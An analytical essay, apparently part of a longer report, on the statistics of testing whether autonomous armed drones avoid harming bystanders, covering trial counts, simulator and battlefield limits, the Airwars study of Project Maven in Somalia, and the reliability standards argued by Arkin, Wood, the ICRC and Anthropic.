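Let *p* be the share of trials with a bystander that the drone fails. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, statisticians usually solve

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

After *n* trials without a failure, where *n* is large, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3.

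| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 100 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 month |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 8 years |

The village with 99 bystanders for every fighter required a recogniser that wrongly flags no more than about one bystander in 10,000. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 trials without a false flag, and 99% confidence takes about 46,000. If the drone wrongly flags one bystander during the trials, 95% confidence requires about 47,000.

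Even a drone that meets the limit will often fail such a test. One that fails in exactly 1 in 10,000 cases has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure, and one that is ten times safer has a 74% chance. Developers therefore need a drone much safer than the limit requires if they want to be likely to pass.

The result is also an average over all the situations in the trials. If 300 of the 30,000 trials involved a surrendering soldier, a run with no failures shows only that the failure rate for surrendering soldiers is below 1%. Children, wounded people and night flights each need enough trials of their own.

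Makers of self-driving cars have the same statistical problem. US roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a car would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated that existing test fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive far enough. They concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence that a car is safe. Armed drones are harder to test because, while car makers can use the traffic their cars will meet, nobody can use real civilians to check whether a drone spares them.

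### Test ranges and simulators

On a test range, the drone carries a dummy warhead, and actors or mannequins play the bystanders. The actors stand where the testers put them and know that nobody will kill them, so they are unlikely to behave quite like a family running from a shelled house. A test in which the drone spares every bystander may therefore be weak evidence that it would spare such a family.

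Trials on a range are not independent either, because they share places, costumes and weather. If 30,000 trials without a failure were split evenly among 30 sites, and the outcome depended entirely on the site, they would count as only 30 independent trials, and the 3/*n* rule would put the failure rate below 10%. Even with a correlation of 0.01 between trials at the same site, they would count as about 2,700, enough to rule out a failure rate of roughly 1 in 900 but not 1 in 10,000.

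The mix of easy and hard cases in a test matters as much as their number. A drone might fail in 0.01% of attacks in open fields and 1% of attacks in streets. If nine in ten trials take place in fields, its average failure rate in testing will be about 1 in 900. In a war where half the attacks are in streets and the rest are in fields, the same drone will fail in about 1 attack in 200.

A simulator can run a million trials overnight, but they all share the simulator's errors. The policies for the racing car and the four-legged robot stayed within their safety limit in simulation but exceeded it on the real machines. Simulators are more useful for finding faults than for proving that none remain. One simulated failure can reveal a real flaw, which engineers can then check on the range.

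Drone makers, unlike car makers, also have to account for an enemy. The Department of Defense requires tests to give confidence that a weapon will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". But the 3/*n* rule assumes that the next case comes from the same pool as the tested ones, and an enemy can create cases from outside it.

### Every update reopens the question

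Retraining a neural network can change all of its weights, so 30,000 failure-free trials of the old version don't establish the failure rate of the new one. The new version may improve in some conditions and get worse in others, as one of the detectors retrained on darkened images did.

If developers release an update every two weeks and run 100 trials a day, each version gets at most 1,400 trials, which can rule out a failure rate of about 1 in 470. Replaying recorded images from earlier trials is much faster and catches many old faults that have returned. But developers who keep correcting errors on the same recordings gradually fit the software to them, and tests on those recordings then make it look safer than it is.

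A US Department of Defense directive requires testing of any change made to a weapon after its first operational tests. Senior officials must review the weapon again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what was approved. The directive also calls for "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but leaves it to officials to work out the numbers.

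### Why the battlefield gives poor feedback

War would supply the realistic cases that a test range lacks, but a drone that explodes on impact destroys its camera and computer. If it has no radio to send video back, its owners may never learn what it hit, and even when it has one, jamming or damage can stop the video before the attack.

The flights missing from the data are not a random sample. Suppose 700 of 1,000 drones send back video and none of the 700 harms a bystander. The 3/*n* rule would put the failure rate below about 0.4%. But if one in ten of the 300 drones that sent no video harmed a bystander, the true rate would be 3%.

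An army may record dead civilians as fighters even when it examines an attack. On 1 April 2018 a US air strike hit a vehicle near El Buur in Somalia. US Africa Command announced the next day that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians (The Intercept, 2019). A year later it admitted that two of the dead were a civilian woman and a child. Anyone using the first announcement as a test result would have counted the strike as a success.

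In its investigation of the strike, the Pentagon acknowledged the two deaths but found that the forces involved had followed standard procedures, according to the Pulitzer Center (2023). Similarly, a drone could kill bystanders and still pass an audit that checks only whether it followed its programmed rules.

The result can depend heavily on which records are used. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions since 2007 at 91 to 167, at least 18 times the five deaths the US military has confirmed. Zahn (2026), in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, writes that the US military has also not accounted for dozens of victims from 2025.

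### The Airwars study of Somalia

On 18 November 2026 Airwars, a group that collects reports of civilian harm, published a study of early AI-assisted targeting. The study, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), compared alleged US strikes in Somalia during the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when the Pentagon's Project Maven arrived at a base there. Project Maven uses AI to find objects in drone video and other data. Its software marked people and vehicles, but humans decided whether to strike, so the study doesn't measure how an autonomous drone would behave.

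The first three rows of the table give the figures reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026). The last row is derived from the first two.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, lowest estimate | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
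| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from one in seven (about 9 of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but these numbers are small. If the underlying risk had not changed, chance alone would produce a difference this large in roughly a quarter of such comparisons.

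Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". According to Bot Mutiny, strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened this rule and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could have raised the number of deaths without any AI.

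It is also unclear how many of the 153 strikes used Maven, because the Pentagon rarely discloses this. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, Kraus (2026) writes that special forces in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found it helpful at times, although more than half of its detections were wrong. Some strikes in the "after" period may therefore have involved no AI.

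It can also be uncertain who carried out a strike. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that Airwars' broad criteria help hold the United States accountable for covert strikes but risk including attacks by others. The study's lowest estimate is 104 deaths in just four years, while Airwars' archived page gives a minimum of 91 since 2007. The study probably includes strikes with weaker evidence of US responsibility.

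Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, which is fair. The same data are too weak to show that Maven increased it. A list of the strikes that used AI, together with investigations on the ground, would allow a much better comparison.

AI's role is clearer in a case outside Somalia, the 2019 US raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat said that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is right, the software's better detection led to bystanders being harmed, because nobody had correctly established who was in the vehicle.

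### Human and machine recognition compared

Reports of Maven's early accuracy vary widely. Trajectory's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites about 80% accuracy for people, vehicles and buildings a week into combat trials in the Middle East. Bot Mutiny, relaying figures from Manson's book, gives less than 30% for the first models in new terrain, and at times less than 10%. Distribution shift could explain some of the gap. Some of the figures may also measure recall and others precision.

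In a comparison first reported by Bloomberg and cited by the Kyiv Independent, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and 30% in snow. There is no figure for the soldiers in snow, and the comparison predates current models. It also tested only tanks, which are much easier to define than bystanders. Kraus, however, describes a live raid in which an algorithm noticed a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

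A fair test would give soldiers and software the same images, background information and time, and count how often each approved an attack on a bystander. In 1,000 such scenes, the soldiers might make this mistake 40 times and the software 30 times, with both making it in 20 of the same scenes. The comparison then depends on the 30 scenes that only one of them got wrong, 20 for the soldiers and 10 for the software. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten, so even 1,000 scenes might not show which is better.

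### Arkin's standard: better than soldiers

Arkin wants an autonomous weapon to obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do in comparable circumstances. He doesn't expect it to be perfect, but he thinks a weapon that met this standard would save lives.

He gives several reasons to think this is possible. A robot feels no anger or fear, and it can hold its fire when it is unsure because it has no need to protect itself. It could also avoid the human habit of making new information fit what one already expects, which he believes contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He expects robots to have better sensors and to combine information from more sources faster than a person can. A robot working alongside soldiers might also deter abuses by reporting them.

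Arkin cites a 2006 survey of US troops in Iraq by the Surgeon General's Office to show how low the human standard can be. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging property. About 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Only 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Angry troops were about twice as likely to behave unethically.

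The survey is good evidence that anger endangers civilians, but it doesn't measure how often soldiers attack bystanders by mistake, which we would need to know to compare them with drones. CNA traced about half of the incidents it studied in Afghanistan to mistaken identity, and a drone can make that mistake even though it doesn't get angry.

Some people who worked on Maven go further than Arkin. Kraus reports that one told Manson "the machine can't be worse than a human". Another claimed that the ten victims of the 2021 Kabul strike would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone cameras sooner. A Google engineer who opposed the project complained that people who say AI will save lives "don't really specify how". The military could test part of the Kabul claim by running a detector over the recorded video and checking whether it finds the children in time.

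The natural way to test Arkin's standard is to compare how often a drone and soldiers harm bystanders in the same missions. The result would support Arkin if the drone's rate were lower and count against him otherwise. This comparison may need fewer trials than testing the drone against an absolute limit. If soldiers wrongly attacked in 2% of scenes with a bystander, 150 trials without a wrongful attack would be enough to show that the drone does better.

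Testers should also count the total harm. If AI halved civilian deaths per strike but strikes increased as much as they did in Somalia, about 20% more civilians would die, and the drone would still pass Arkin's test.

### Wood's standard: predictable enough for the mission

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood 2026, Texas National Security Review) argues that critics are wrong to ask whether an autonomous weapon can distinguish civilians from fighters, because the law places that duty on the people who attack, not on their weapons. A rifle or a bomb can't distinguish anyone, yet it is lawful to use one against the right target. In Wood's view, a commander needs to know whether an autonomous weapon is predictable enough for a particular mission.

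Wood's main example is an enemy headquarters in a city, with many soldiers and five to ten civilians inside. He assumes the target is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood concludes that choosing the bomb would be illegal, since the law requires attackers to minimise harm to civilians.

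An obvious objection is that the bomb's civilian victims happen to be near a target, while the drone selects a cleaner and shoots her. Wood replies that the drone isn't an agent and makes no choices, but carries out a process that a commander, knowing roughly what harm to expect, has directed at the headquarters. He acknowledges that a core contention of the article is controversial. Whether or not it is legally sound, the drone has failed to recognise the cleaner as a bystander, and shooting her would break a strict order never to harm one.

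The example also makes the measurement easy. If the bomb would kill ten civilians and the drone about four, a few dozen realistic trials could show which is safer. It would be much harder to compare the autonomous drone with a piloted one that might kill nobody, or with waiting until the cleaners have gone home.

The law judges attackers by the information they could reasonably have. Wood therefore argues that infantry in a trench must recognise a helpless enemy in cases where a pilot overhead need not. In his view, this does not reward armies for fitting drones with poor cameras, because a weapon's limits restrict where commanders may use it, and the most limited weapons are acceptable only for critical missions. He is more optimistic about surrender, and says machines can reliably recognise gestures such as raised hands.

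Tests could check both points. Before each trial, commanders would write down how many bystanders they expect the drone to harm, and testers would compare the forecasts with the results. If forecasts of three to five deaths were usually right, including in unfamiliar buildings, that would support Wood. If the actual number ranged from none to 20, commanders could not make the judgement he asks of them. Testing his claim about surrender would require trials at the angles and speeds of a real attack.

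### The Red Cross and Anthropic

The ICRC wants to rule out autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently predict, and those that target people. Wood also makes predictability a condition, but they differ on whether to exclude a whole class of weapons in advance or judge each use. The case for the ICRC's first demand would be stronger if failure rates varied widely between similar-looking villages, and weaker if forecasts held up in places the developers had never seen.

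Measurements can test only part of the case for the ban on targeting people. If drones reliably recognised surrender, injury and civilians with weapons, the practical argument for the ban would be weaker. The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds to letting a machine process determine who dies, and even a very low error rate would not resolve that objection.

On 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that the necessary guardrails "don't exist today". But he accepted that such weapons may prove critical for national defence, and said the department had not taken up Anthropic's offer of joint research on making the systems more reliable.

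In his statement, Amodei gives no error rate and does not say how reliable a model would need to be. Later evidence partly supports his claim, including the November 2026 tests in which models often marked civilians as targets. But those tests did not measure accuracy in real attacks, and developers have released stronger models since February. A low failure rate in realistic trials, with the model running on the drone's own computer, would count against the claim.

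According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon replied that it wanted Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow the military to use its models "for any lawful purpose". This demand did not depend on how reliable the models were. Under those terms, the military would judge whether a model is reliable enough for a given weapon, and it would need the same trials to do so.
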